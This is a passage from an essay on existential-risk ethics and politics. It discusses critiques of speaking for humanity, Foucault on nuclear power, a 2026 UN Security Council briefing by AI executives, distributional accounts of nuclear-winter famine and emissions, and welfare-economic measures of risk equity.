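But American leaders took these measures to protect the United States and did not claim these powers on humanity's behalf. The case shows that fear of catastrophe can concentrate power, but that is at least as strong an objection to national security as to Sears's alternative. To show that appeals to humanity are more dangerous, a critic would need cases in which a government used them to gain exceptional powers. Larger stakes might well justify larger powers, but so far this is mostly a prediction.

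As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of catastrophe from its ethics. Scientists would ask what could cause a global catastrophe or kill everyone, while philosophers would ask how bad extinction would be and which futures are good. A climate modeller doesn't need to decide what future lives are worth to estimate how much sunlight the smoke from burning cities would block, so people with very different values can use the estimate.

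Jasanoff's work suggests that the separation can never be complete, because the modeller also has to choose what to report. Cremer and Kemp accept that values will always enter risk analysis, and that judging whether a safety measure is proportionate requires ethics. Their proposal works best for extinction, which nearly everyone wants to avoid. It is less helpful for collapse or dystopia, because defining either one requires a value judgement.

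They also want the field to be more diverse and citizens' assemblies to judge its policy recommendations. They argue that diverse groups solve problems better, and that ordinary citizens would be unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future.

A longtermist can reply that the living are an unrepresentative minority too, since on Bostrom's figures almost everyone affected has yet to be born. The unborn cannot deliberate, so this doesn't identify anyone else to consult, but it is a reason for present voters to show restraint. Small peoples have a more immediate complaint, because in a global assembly of 1,000 members chosen by lot, each member would stand for about eight million people, and a people of one million would usually have no member. Majority rule over humanity could therefore repeat the problem critics find in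 adding up humanity's losses.

### Foucault and the bomb

Other critics draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In 1976 he contrasted the traditional power of a sovereign, which rests on the right to kill, with biopower, by which modern states manage the life of whole populations through means such as public health. He thought managing a population could also become a reason for slaughter, and he regarded Nazism as the extreme case.

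Davidson's *Extinctiopolitics* (2022) extends the idea to Bostrom and Ord, who in his view want to optimise the future life of the species by predicting and preventing whatever might end it. He also uses Freud's notion of a screen memory, a recollection that covers up a more troubling one, to argue that the image of humanity dying together calls the climate crisis to mind but obscures the capitalist economy behind it.

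The comparison with biopolitics fits Bostrom's arithmetic, because he treats humanity as a stock of present and future life. The Freudian claim is much harder to test, because a critic could take either attention to climate change or silence about it as a sign of repression. Davidson also mistakes Ord's one-in-six estimate, which covers every existential catastrophe, for the chance of extinction alone.

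The political theorist Dan Zimmer, in *The Power to Kill Life Itself* (2025), uses Foucault to defend a limited kind of universalism. He starts from a March 1976 lecture in which Foucault said that nuclear weapons created a paradox for modern power. A sovereign proves its sovereignty by being able to kill, but a state that used a large thermonuclear arsenal could destroy both the population it governs and itself. Foucault was also alarmed by genetic engineering and spoke of viruses that nobody could control.

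Foucault usually distrusted people who claimed to speak for everyone. He preferred the "specific intellectual", who speaks from close knowledge of one area, such as prisons. In an interview that June, however, he singled out J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Atomic scientists spoke from specialised knowledge, but Foucault allowed that their discourse could also be "the discourse of the universal", because the nuclear threat affected all humankind.

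Zimmer concludes that Foucault rejected timeless universals, such as a fixed human nature, but could accept a universal that history had produced. When Foucault was born in 1926, nobody could kill everyone. Hydrogen bombs and genetic engineering changed that, and gave humanity the unity in shared danger that Anders had described. This unity does not rely on the European idea of Man that Wynter attacked.

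Zimmer's account of Foucault's career is less certain. He suggests that the bomb helped lead Foucault to abandon his theory of biopolitics, but his evidence is mostly timing. In January 1976 Foucault called sovereignty an essential component of modern power, and by June he wanted political theorists to "cut off the king's head". Zimmer knows of only three occasions when Foucault discussed nuclear weapons, and he concedes that any explanation must be speculative. The argument about universals doesn't depend on this account.

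That argument gives an expert grounds to warn everyone, but no right to decide for them. Foucault described a new figure, the "absolute savant", who can benefit life or irrevocably destroy it, in the service of the state or against it. Zimmer counts artificial intelligence researchers among today's examples.

### The Security Council in September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the heads of three AI companies briefed the UN Security Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform developers use to share AI models. According to *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, a Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel, Amodei said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He also called AI the most important global security issue.

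This was a securitising move with humanity as the referent object, but Amodei did not ask for emergency powers. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. Governments could do all of this through ordinary treaties and regulation.

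None of the three executives held public office. Like Oppenheimer, they drew their authority from specialised knowledge of a technology whose dangers could affect everyone. But Altman and Amodei, unlike Oppenheimer, also had a commercial stake in the technology, because they run competing companies that build the systems they were warning about. They might also find strict testing rules easier to afford than smaller rivals would. Delangue defended open-source models, on which his own company depends. These commercial interests are a good reason to seek independent advice, although they do not make any of the executives wrong.

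Altman partly disclaimed the authority to decide. He said the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments had to help shape them. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) also reports his warning that anyone who claimed to be AI's only trustworthy steward could use that belief "to justify almost anything else". Hobson and Corry make a very similar objection. Still, the companies had already decided to build these systems. Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, which leaves Anthropic to judge what is necessary.

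The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also spoke, had a clearer mandate as co-chair of a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly had created. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he urged governments to reject the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, because the race resulted from the companies' own choices. He thus described a danger to every nation without presenting humanity as its cause.

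The Security Council, which was the audience, did not represent all of humanity equally either. Under the UN Charter, it acts on behalf of all member states, but only fifteen sit on it, and none of the five permanent members, which hold vetoes, is African or Latin American. Britain said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, France wanted an international framework, and China called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, but the United States opposed a global regulator and wanted governments to build their own institutions. By the theory's test, the executives' move had not succeeded, because a member with a veto had not accepted it.

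President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Critics of universal authority might find his suspicion familiar. But he also said that the United States was well ahead of China and intended to stay ahead, so his refusal to let anyone decide for humanity protected the American lead too.

### If nobody decides for humanity

If no one is allowed to decide for humanity, the decisions stay with whoever can already make them. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and people in Lagos or La Paz would suffer from a nuclear war without having any say in it. The complaint that a few people decide for everyone therefore applies to the present system at least as strongly as to any global authority critics fear. Hobson and Corry recognise that the effects of such hazards cross borders but do not say who should respond.

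Global authority has also been hard to establish. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that no attempt to securitise nuclear weapons or climate change at the level of humanity has succeeded. They argue that sovereign states depend on the idea of an open-ended future, which clashes with warnings that humanity's time may run out. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's later work, examines how states came to adopt the atomic bomb. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post by the same author, explains that people at the time disagreed about whether the bomb endangered all humanity. If these accounts are right, the more immediate danger is that states will fail to act together.

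Countries can act together without a world government. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) proposes "common security" among the great powers, in which rivals seek safety together rather than at each other's expense. That could lower the risk of nuclear war, although smaller countries would still depend on the great powers' good behaviour.

Weaker states can also use the language of humanity against stronger ones. In 2017, 122 governments without nuclear weapons voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They wrote in its preamble that the risks of these weapons concern "the security of all humanity", and recognised the disproportionate harm that nuclear-weapon activities have done to Indigenous peoples. Hobson and Corry feared that powerful interests would pose as humanity, but in this case the nuclear-armed states stayed away. None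 of them has joined the treaty, so its supporters have not been able to disarm anyone.

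## Distributional accounts: who produces catastrophic risk and who bears it

The states that own nuclear weapons stayed away from the 2017 treaty banning them. If the largest of these states fought a nuclear war, most of the dead might be people who starved in countries that took no part. Distributional accounts treat this disparity as central to the danger, and judge a catastrophe by who produces it, who bears it and who gets protection. There is much better evidence about who would suffer and who controls the dangerous technologies than about whether inequality makes catastrophe more likely.

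### One hazard, two towns

Disaster researchers commonly treat risk as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

An earthquake in an empty desert puts nobody at risk, because nobody is in its path and exposure is zero.

Two imaginary towns of 100,000 people show how the formula works. Each has a 2 percent chance of a strong earthquake in any year. In the first town, 80,000 people live in brick houses on soft ground, and an earthquake would kill 5 percent of them, or 4,000 people. That averages 80 deaths a year (0.02 × 80,000 × 0.05). In the second town, only 20,000 people live on soft ground, and their houses are stronger, so an earthquake would kill 0.5 percent of them, or 100 people. That averages 2 deaths a year. The hazard is the same, but the first town's risk is 40 times as high, because four times as many people are exposed and each of them is ten times as likely to die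 in an earthquake.

A planner who wanted only to minimise total deaths would also want to know this, and might well start with the first town. But if rebuilding it cost more per life saved than some project elsewhere, the planner would leave the brick houses as they are. Someone with a distributional view could still object that the people in them bear far more risk than their neighbours.

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter based on a 2018 paper, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) applied the formula to existential risk. They thought researchers had concentrated on hazards big enough to kill everyone directly and had neglected "boring apocalypses", slower routes to extinction in which a modest shock brings down a fragile society. They summarized a hazard as what kills us, a vulnerability as how we die, and exposure as the link between the two.

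Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some come with being human, such as the need for regular food. Others exist because nobody has acted, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids, or because people have built something fragile, such as a food supply that depends on a few staple crops. People also keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. The United States, for example, combines its president's sole launch authority with a readiness to fire nuclear weapons on warning from sensors that can fail. Liu and colleagues quote the economist Kenneth Boulding, who observed that nuclear weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody.

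Liu and colleagues compare the last three groups to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. A lawyer would ask who had been negligent, but they mostly describe weaknesses of humanity as a whole. Their list of cultural vulnerabilities includes norms that favour large families and customs that help Ebola spread, which many readers will associate with poorer countries. It also includes distrust of governments and worldwide demand for the same foods. A researcher can use the formula to ask which people are at risk and who put them there, but can also use it without asking either question.

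The approach has spread, and Jehn, Engler and colleagues note in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* that some researchers add people's response as a fourth component of risk. The United Nations disaster-risk office has used similar reasoning. According to the blog post *What could go wrong?*, its researchers surveyed experts about 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe if combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures.

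### Who would starve after a nuclear war

Nuclear winter is one of the few global catastrophes for which researchers have estimated the effects country by country. Smoke from burning cities would carry soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. The best-known estimates of the resulting famine come from Xia and colleagues (2022). For six possible amounts of soot, they used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food would remain, then calculated the calories available in each country. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, compares their work with that of a more sceptical team.

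| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war between the United States, its allies and Russia, with attacks on seven countries including China. The final column applies if international food trade stops, people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day while the rest starve. The model used the 2010 population, 6.7 billion in the countries studied. In every row, hunger threatens at least nine times as many people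 as the explosions kill.

The cold would do most damage to farming in the middle and high latitudes of the northern hemisphere. If 27 million tonnes of soot entered the atmosphere, calories from crops and fish would fall by 30 to 86 percent in China, Russia, the United States, France, North Korea and Britain, but by less than 10 percent in India, Pakistan and Israel. A war between India and Pakistan could therefore damage British harvests more than Indian ones, although the bombing itself would devastate both countries. This contradicts the common expectation that the poorest countries always suffer most from a global hazard.

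Wealth still helps in other ways. Americans feed a great deal of grain to animals, and if they ate half of it themselves, the United States could still feed its population in the milder scenarios. A country whose people already eat most of their grain has much less to redirect. New England farmers made a similar adjustment after the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815 and cooled the climate, selling livestock they could no longer feed.

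With 150 million tonnes of soot, crop calories worldwide would fall by about 90 percent within three or four years. In most countries, fewer than a quarter of people would survive the first two years. Australia would do best because its population could live largely on wheat, which might grow there almost as well as before, or better. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Xia and colleagues expected both to receive refugees from Asia and elsewhere. They also warned that national averages could hide large differences within a country.

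In the mildest scenario, there would be enough food for everyone if people shared it evenly across the world, even if farmers kept all their animals. The 255 million people go without food because the modellers assumed closed borders. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough for everyone if people shared food worldwide, wasted none of it and ate all the crops now grown for animals. Such sharing is hard to imagine, given that between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, when farmers produced more than enough food for everyone.

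The end of trade is an assumption rather than a finding. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, also assumed that all imports and exports would stop. It left out food already awaiting export, mostly milk powder and frozen meat, because this would help only for a while. For people in a country that imports its food, whether favoured countries kept exporting could matter as much as the amount of soot.

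The amount of soot is also disputed. The 2025 review reports that Reisner and colleagues expect cities to produce less soot, and the soot to spread less widely, than Xia and colleagues do. Congress asked for an independent assessment in 2021, and Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found major gaps in the evidence at every stage between the explosions and their effects on society. According to the National Academies, the uncertainty is greatest about the fires and their smoke, and about the later stages in which people decide how to respond, and it accumulates from one stage to the next. Their assessment left out radioactive fallout.

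The death tolls in the table are therefore much less certain than their precision suggests. If Reisner and colleagues are right, a real war would probably resemble the upper rows, where there could be enough food for everyone and survival would depend mainly on politics. The war would then be less deadly, but the case for studying distribution would be stronger. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, another review, also stresses that the long-term outcome depends on how people adapt, for example by developing foods they could still produce in the cold. It calls for field trials because much of this is untested.

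### Who produces the danger

In *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, Jones (2023) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to laboratory accidents and malicious individuals, and too little to global injustice. Her evidence comes from climate change. Between 1751 and 2017, the United States produced about 25 percent of all carbon dioxide emissions, and the European Union and Britain another 22 percent. India, Africa and South America produced about 3 percent each. Yet poorer countries are generally more vulnerable to warming and have less money to adapt.

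Emissions also differ sharply by income. From 1990 to 2015, the richest tenth of the world's people were responsible for 52 percent of emissions and the poorest half for 7 percent, which works out to about 37 times as much per person in the richest tenth. About a fifth of the richest tenth's emissions came from citizens of China and India, so comparing only countries would miss many of the people responsible.

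These figures, which Jones gathered from other researchers, are good evidence of who caused the hazard, because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming, whoever emits it. Her broader claim is that colonial exploitation helped create both the emissions and the poverty that leaves people exposed to their effects. That claim depends on a historical interpretation like the one Malm and Hornborg defended in the Anthropocene dispute.

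She criticises other researchers for overlooking unequal responsibility. Ord, for instance, describes climate change as "the aggregation of small effects from the choices of everyone in the world". Liu and colleagues likewise discuss climate change without mentioning that some people contributed far more than others.

Jones thinks the omission also leads to worse policy. Rich countries, especially the United States, long resisted demands for fairness in climate negotiations, and poorer countries refused to accept limits that might keep them poor. She blames this for decades of delay. She also points out that foreign investors can bring claims against governments that introduce carbon taxes or refuse permits for fossil fuel projects, and that debt repayments leave poor countries with less to spend on adaptation. These specific mechanisms are more convincing than a general link between injustice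 and risk, because each is a way an unequal arrangement could obstruct a particular policy.

But fairness did not guarantee agreement. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for industrialised countries, using a list drawn up in 1992. As emissions grew rapidly in China and elsewhere, many people in richer countries came to see the list as outdated. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the strict division. Jones presents climate change as one example and calls for research on other dangers, where the pattern may differ. Nobody causes a volcanic eruption, for instance, though governments can still neglect the people living nearby.

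*Who shapes global risk?* (Jehn 2026), a blog post that reviews earlier studies, extends the argument about responsibility to other hazards. Two countries own almost 90 percent of all nuclear weapons, and 28 companies produce and maintain the American ones. About 100 fossil fuel producers account for a vast amount of carbon dioxide emissions. A few companies build the most powerful AI models, though Jehn's list of the biggest companies leaves out Google.

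Jehn's figure attributes emissions to the companies that extracted the fuel, whereas Jones attributes them to countries and income groups. Both methods are defensible. The same tonne of carbon dioxide can count against an oil company, the country where a driver burned the petrol, or the driver's income group. As in Agarwal and Narain's dispute over natural sinks, the choice of accounting rule affects who looks responsible.

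Jehn uses Sandberg and Nelson's (2020) model of biological attacks to explain why institutions may be more dangerous than lone terrorists. In the model, an attacker has to complete four steps: work out a method, make it work, avoid capture and spread the agent worldwide. Suppose that a small group has a 10 percent chance at each step and a state programme has a 70 percent chance. The group's chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000 (0.1^4), while the programme's is about 24 percent (0.7^4), so one such programme would be as dangerous as about 2,400 groups. These numbers are invented, but they show why resources can matter more than the number of people who want to do harm. Sandberg and Nelson acknowledge that the advantage would shrink if technology made every step easy.

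Concentrated control of a danger does not prove that the concentration makes it worse. If the United States and Russia divided their warheads equally among 50 countries, ownership would be much fairer, but an accident or a war might be more likely. Jehn also suggests that the American military could be the largest contributor to global risk, but he offers no way to add up warheads, emissions and autonomous weapons. His evidence is more useful for identifying who could reduce a danger. For example, two governments could dismantle most of the world's nuclear weapons without humanity as a whole first changing its behaviour.

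### Does inequality make catastrophe more likely?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that inequality increases the danger to everyone. *Inequality’s contribution to global catastrophic risk*, a preprint that Jehn announced in March 2026, describes two ways this could happen. Inequality may destroy trust and make people less willing to share information, which would make it harder for them to act together. It may also weaken democracies, which, according to the preprint, suffer fewer deaths in disasters and invest the most in preventing global catastrophes. The preprint concludes that redistributing wealth is necessary to avoid the worst outcomes.

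They base this on existing studies of societal collapse and modern disasters. They call inequality a risk factor, a term that in medicine can mean anything associated with a higher chance of illness, even if it doesn't cause it. They clearly mean that inequality is a cause, but much of this kind of evidence shows only an association. Democracies with low inequality also tend to be rich and well administered, which could explain why fewer of their people die in disasters.

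An analysis of democracies published by Project Syndicate supports one part of the argument. More unequal countries were more likely to suffer democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders weaken the press, the courts or elections. Sweden, which was more equal than 87 percent of democracies, had about a 4 percent risk of backsliding in 2017. A democracy's age made no detectable difference, and national income made less difference than inequality, which makes it less likely that wealth explains the whole pattern. But some other difference between countries could still affect both inequality and backsliding. Backsliding may also increase inequality, because leaders who escape the control of the courts may enrich their friends.

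Even if inequality damages democracy, global risk may not rise, since democracy may reduce some dangers and leave others unchanged. A country could become less democratic without building more dangerous weapons, and the United States, Britain and France built nuclear arsenals as democracies. But the forum post *democratic resilience* notes that established democracies rarely if ever fight one another, and that European citizens' assemblies have recommended stricter climate policies than their governments had adopted.

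Claims about history face a similar problem. The Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality* summarises an event on Luke Kemp's work, where one conclusion was that rising inequality lay behind every major societal collapse. But most large societies in recorded history have been very unequal, including during centuries when they did not collapse. To show that inequality made the difference, a historian would need to compare the societies that fell with equally unequal ones that survived. Schmidt and Juijn are more cautious in *Inequality and the Long Term Future*. They find a good case for reducing income inequality because of its short- and medium-term effects, but describe their argument that this could also reduce existential risk as somewhat speculative.

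The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has set out a research programme on how global injustice drives catastrophic risk. It suggests that injustice contributes to hazards such as war, increases people's exposure and vulnerability, and slows recovery. The programme also covers past catastrophes, including European colonisation of the Americas, which may have killed more than 80 percent of the Indigenous population. The centre acknowledges that its own privileged position rests partly on that history. The claim that injustice slows recovery has the most support, since it draws on more than a century of disaster research. The wider claim that injustice drives global risk is still mostly a proposal for research.

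### When a disaster reaches everyone

A practical objection is that reducing inequality may be a slow way to reduce risk. Changing how a country distributes income can take decades, but a government could take its missiles off high alert without redistributing anything. If an engineered virus might appear in five years, a vaccine programme looks more urgent than tax reform.

This is a good objection to treating redistribution as the main remedy, but a distributional account can also recommend quick, specific measures. Governments could store grain in countries that depend on imports, or agree in advance to keep exporting food after a disaster. Liu and colleagues also caution against relying only on technical solutions, because politicians may seize on a simple one and neglect the institutions needed to make it work. A vaccine, for instance, does little for people whose governments cannot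 obtain or deliver it.

Another objection is that the distribution of harm matters less as a disaster becomes more severe. If a famine kills 10 percent of people in a rich country and 40 percent in a poor one, the poor country's death rate is four times as high. If a worse famine kills 90 and 99 percent, the rates are almost equal, and at extinction they are identical. Liu and colleagues accept that exposure and vulnerability hardly matter for the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable.

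Comparing survival rates instead of death rates gives a different result. In the milder famine, people in the rich country are one and a half times as likely to survive (90 percent against 60). In the worse one, they are ten times as likely (10 percent against 1). By this measure, inequality grows as the disaster gets worse and disappears only if nobody survives. Responsibility would remain unequal even if nobody survived, because a government that started the final war would have done more to cause it than a farmer who died in it.

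Most disasters would also stop short of extinction, at least at first. According to the 2025 review, a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, an older essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, says the same of most catastrophic risks and names artificial general intelligence as the only known technology highly likely to kill everyone. A nuclear war could still lead to extinction if the survivors all died later, perhaps from hunger, disease or another war. Whether they did could depend on who they were, what they had left and whether they helped one another. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction therefore also has reason to study catastrophes that affect people unequally.

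That reply is weaker for a hazard that would kill everyone quickly. It also does not show that a more equal disaster would be safer for the species. Suppose a very large war left only enough food to give one person in five 1,911 kilocalories a day. Shared equally, the food would provide about 380 kilocalories each, and everyone would starve. Giving full rations to a fifth of the people would keep that fifth alive, but somebody would have to choose them. If the choice followed wealth or nationality, the poor would die so that others could live. A lottery would give everyone the same chance of survival, but four out of five people would still die.

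## Measuring catastrophe by distribution: what the mathematics allows

Decision analysts and welfare economists have worked for more than forty years on how to measure the fairness of a risk. They did so independently of the STS critique and mostly with ordinary hazards in mind. Their work is relevant to that critique because it shows which differences between two catastrophes can be captured by a measure of distribution.

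The decision analyst Ralph Keeney (1980) was interested in projects such as power plants, where a small group may bear the risk while others get the benefit. In *Equity and Public Risk*, published the same year, he showed that spreading such a risk more evenly, though it seems fairer, can make the worst outcomes more likely.

### Equal risks and larger disasters

A case with two people shows Keeney's result. Suppose one of them has a 20 percent risk of dying and the other has none. A planner could instead give each of them a 10 percent risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way. The risks are independent, meaning that one person's death does not change the other's risk.

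| Risks | Neither dies | Exactly one dies | Both die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 percent and 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10 percent each | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The equal split makes it slightly more likely that nobody dies (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), but also creates a 1 percent chance that both die (0.1 × 0.1).

The same result holds for other numbers. Let the risks be p and q, with p the larger, and let the planner move an amount d of risk from the more exposed person to the other. The chance that both die goes from pq to (p − d)(q + d), an increase of d(p − q − d). This is positive whenever the planner narrows the gap without reversing it. The chance that neither dies rises by the same amount, because the expected number of deaths stays fixed.

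Now suppose the planner judges only by the death toll, counting the first death as a loss of 1 and the second as a further loss of s. The unequal split has an average loss of 0.20. The equal split has an average loss of 0.18 + 0.01(1 + s), or 0.19 + 0.01s, which is smaller only if s is below 1. A planner who prefers the equal split must therefore think the second death matters less than the first. But someone averse to catastrophe thinks two deaths are more than twice as bad as one.

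A planner can avoid the contradiction by valuing equal chances for their own sake, as well as counting deaths. Such a planner accepts a higher chance of a double death in exchange for fairness, and the theorem does not show that the added risk outweighs the fairness.

The theorem applies only to risks with the same expected number of deaths, and it requires precise probabilities. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, points out that nobody has such probabilities for dangers like artificial intelligence or geoengineering. We therefore cannot use Keeney's definition to determine whether these risks are more catastrophic than others, although they are the ones people usually call catastrophic.

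### Risks that people share

Independence between people's deaths is a reasonable assumption for household accidents but a poor one for global catastrophes. If a million people each had an independent 1 percent risk of dying, the death toll would almost always be within 300 of 10,000. Killing most of them would take something that threatens many people at once, such as a nuclear war or a new virus.

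In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) worked out what happens to Keeney's result when risks are linked. For two people, the result still holds if equalising their risks doesn't lower the correlation between them. If the correlation falls far enough, the conflict disappears. In one of their examples, two people start with independent risks of death of 1/2 and 1/4, so both die with probability 1/8. A policy then equalises their risks at 3/8 each and ensures that they never die together.

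A government can also share the risk of a disaster that kills many people more equally without making any death toll more likely. *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2008) describes a hurricane approaching a country with two cities of equal size. To put numbers on this example, suppose each city has a 20 percent chance of a direct hit that would kill everyone in it. The government can protect one city completely, leaving the other with a 20 percent risk, or split its budget, leaving both with a 10 percent risk. Splitting the budget is fairer, and under either policy there is a 20 percent chance that half the population will die.

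Equality and correlation can also rise together. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that evens out differences between drivers but has a software fault that could make every car crash on the same day.

People who want governments to share protection more fairly therefore don't have to accept larger catastrophes, but they need to look at how the protection works. Storing grain in several regions could make people's risks more equal and a general famine less likely. Relying on one vaccine factory for the whole world could also make risks more equal, but its failure would leave everyone exposed.

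### Fair chances and fair outcomes

A lottery for scarce food gives everyone the same chance, but afterwards some people eat and others starve. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) distinguished ex ante equity, which is fairness in the chances people face beforehand, from ex post equity, which is fairness in what happens to them.

The economist Peter Diamond had used this difference against utilitarianism in 1967. Suppose that one of two people must die. A utilitarian who adds up expected well-being rates tossing a coin and picking one of them as equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was fairer.

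*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) adds an option in which the coin decides whether both people live or both die. It then applies several social welfare functions, which are formulas that turn everyone's well-being into a single score. The table below counts being alive as 1 and being dead as 0.

The prioritarian functions give extra weight to people who are badly off, here by taking the square root of each person's expected well-being (the ex ante version) or of the well-being each person ends up with (the ex post version). Marc Fleurbaey's function finds, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be as good as that outcome if everyone had it, then averages those levels. Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber's function has an adjustable term for shared fates, set here at 0.5 so that it penalises joint deaths.

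| Welfare function | Coin decides if both live or both die | Coin decides who dies | Planner picks who dies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fleurbaey | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bommier and Zuber | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The ex ante prioritarian function avoids Diamond's objection because it ranks the coin toss above picking a victim. It also gives a planner reason to protect the people in most danger first, even if the money would save as many lives elsewhere. Cutting someone's risk from 90 to 80 percent adds 0.13 to the score, while cutting it from 20 to 10 percent adds only 0.05. But the function does not take into account whether people die together.

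Fleurbaey's function scores a shared fate higher because a shared fate avoids leaving one person dead and the other alive. Bommier and Zuber's function, with this setting, scores it lower. Neither distinguishes the coin toss from picking a victim. No row has three different scores, so none of these functions responds to both fair chances and catastrophe. Bernard and colleagues suggest that policymakers who care about both may have to weigh them as separate criteria. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating life or death prospects*, are somewhat more hopeful, finding that when the only outcomes are life and death, there are more ways to respect both ex ante and ex post aims than in general.

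Some of the alternatives can favour an option that gives everyone a worse chance, which is a serious drawback. Suppose both people share a fate and have a 30 percent chance of survival. Fleurbaey's function, with square roots, scores this at 0.30 and a coin toss that would save one of them at 0.25, even though the coin toss gives each person a 50 percent chance of survival. People facing that choice could reasonably complain that the planner was protecting equality at their expense.

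Economists' usual methods avoid the problem because they don't account for whether many deaths happen at once. Rheinberger and Treich point out that standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per life. It therefore treats one certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equally bad.

### What people say they prefer

The formulas do not show whether anyone should fear one large disaster more than many small ones, so researchers have asked people. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked respondents to choose between the certain loss of one unidentified person in a group and an independent risk of death for every member. With 100 people at a risk of 1 percent each, there is a 26 percent chance that two or more die. Of 118 respondents, 100 accepted the certain loss. The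 researchers saw this as aversion to catastrophe. But if respondents assumed that the victim would be chosen at random, everyone's risk was 1 percent in either case, and they could avoid the larger death tolls without giving up any fairness.

When L. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks. Keller and Sarin also asked how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. One option gave everybody a 10 percent risk of death, and the other gave northerners a 5 percent risk and southerners 15 percent. All but one of the 53 chose equal risks.

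Rheinberger and Treich count the islanders' case among the evidence that people accept catastrophic risk, because equal risks spread the possible death tolls more widely. But the spread barely differs. The standard deviation of the death toll is 3.00 with equal risks and 2.96 with unequal ones. The answers are good evidence that people care about fairness, but very weak evidence about their attitudes to catastrophe.

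Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it in the studies they reviewed. Most of the questions in those studies put fewer than 1,000 lives at stake, and most respondents were Americans or Europeans. Their answers are a weak guide to what people in Dhaka or La Paz would think about a war that might kill billions.

### Why equality cannot explain what is wrong with extinction

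In a hypothetical population of 100, if 99 people die and one survives, the outcome is unequal. If the survivor then dies too, the outcome becomes perfectly equal, and someone who cared only about equality would have to call this an improvement. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. It means that a measure of inequality alone is not enough to explain why extinction is bad.

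Most welfare functions avoid this result because they also count well-being, so they give extinction the lowest possible score. But some of them give little weight to the last deaths. Applied to the same 100 people, Fleurbaey's function with square roots falls from 1 to 0.0001 when 99 die, and only from 0.0001 to 0 when the last one does. Parfit judged the reverse, that the larger loss comes when a war kills the last survivors as well. The calculation leaves out everyone who might have lived later. An analyst could add them and reach Parfit's conclusion, but it would then come entirely from the additional lives and not from the distribution.

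Defenders of treating humanity as a single subject are therefore right that distribution is not all that matters. Their critics can accept this without giving up much, since people who object to unequal danger usually also want everyone to survive.

### Ten peoples

In another hypothetical world, there are ten peoples with a million members each. One possible disaster kills a tenth of each people. Another kills every member of one people, chosen by lottery, and no one else.

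Either disaster kills a million people and leaves nine million alive, and everyone faces a 10 percent risk beforehand. The death toll, the inequality between individuals and the inequality in their chances are therefore the same, so each function in the table above gives the two disasters equal scores. Yet ten peoples remain after one disaster and nine after the other. Without the lottery, an ex ante measure would reflect that some individuals bore all the risk, but not that they belonged to the same people.

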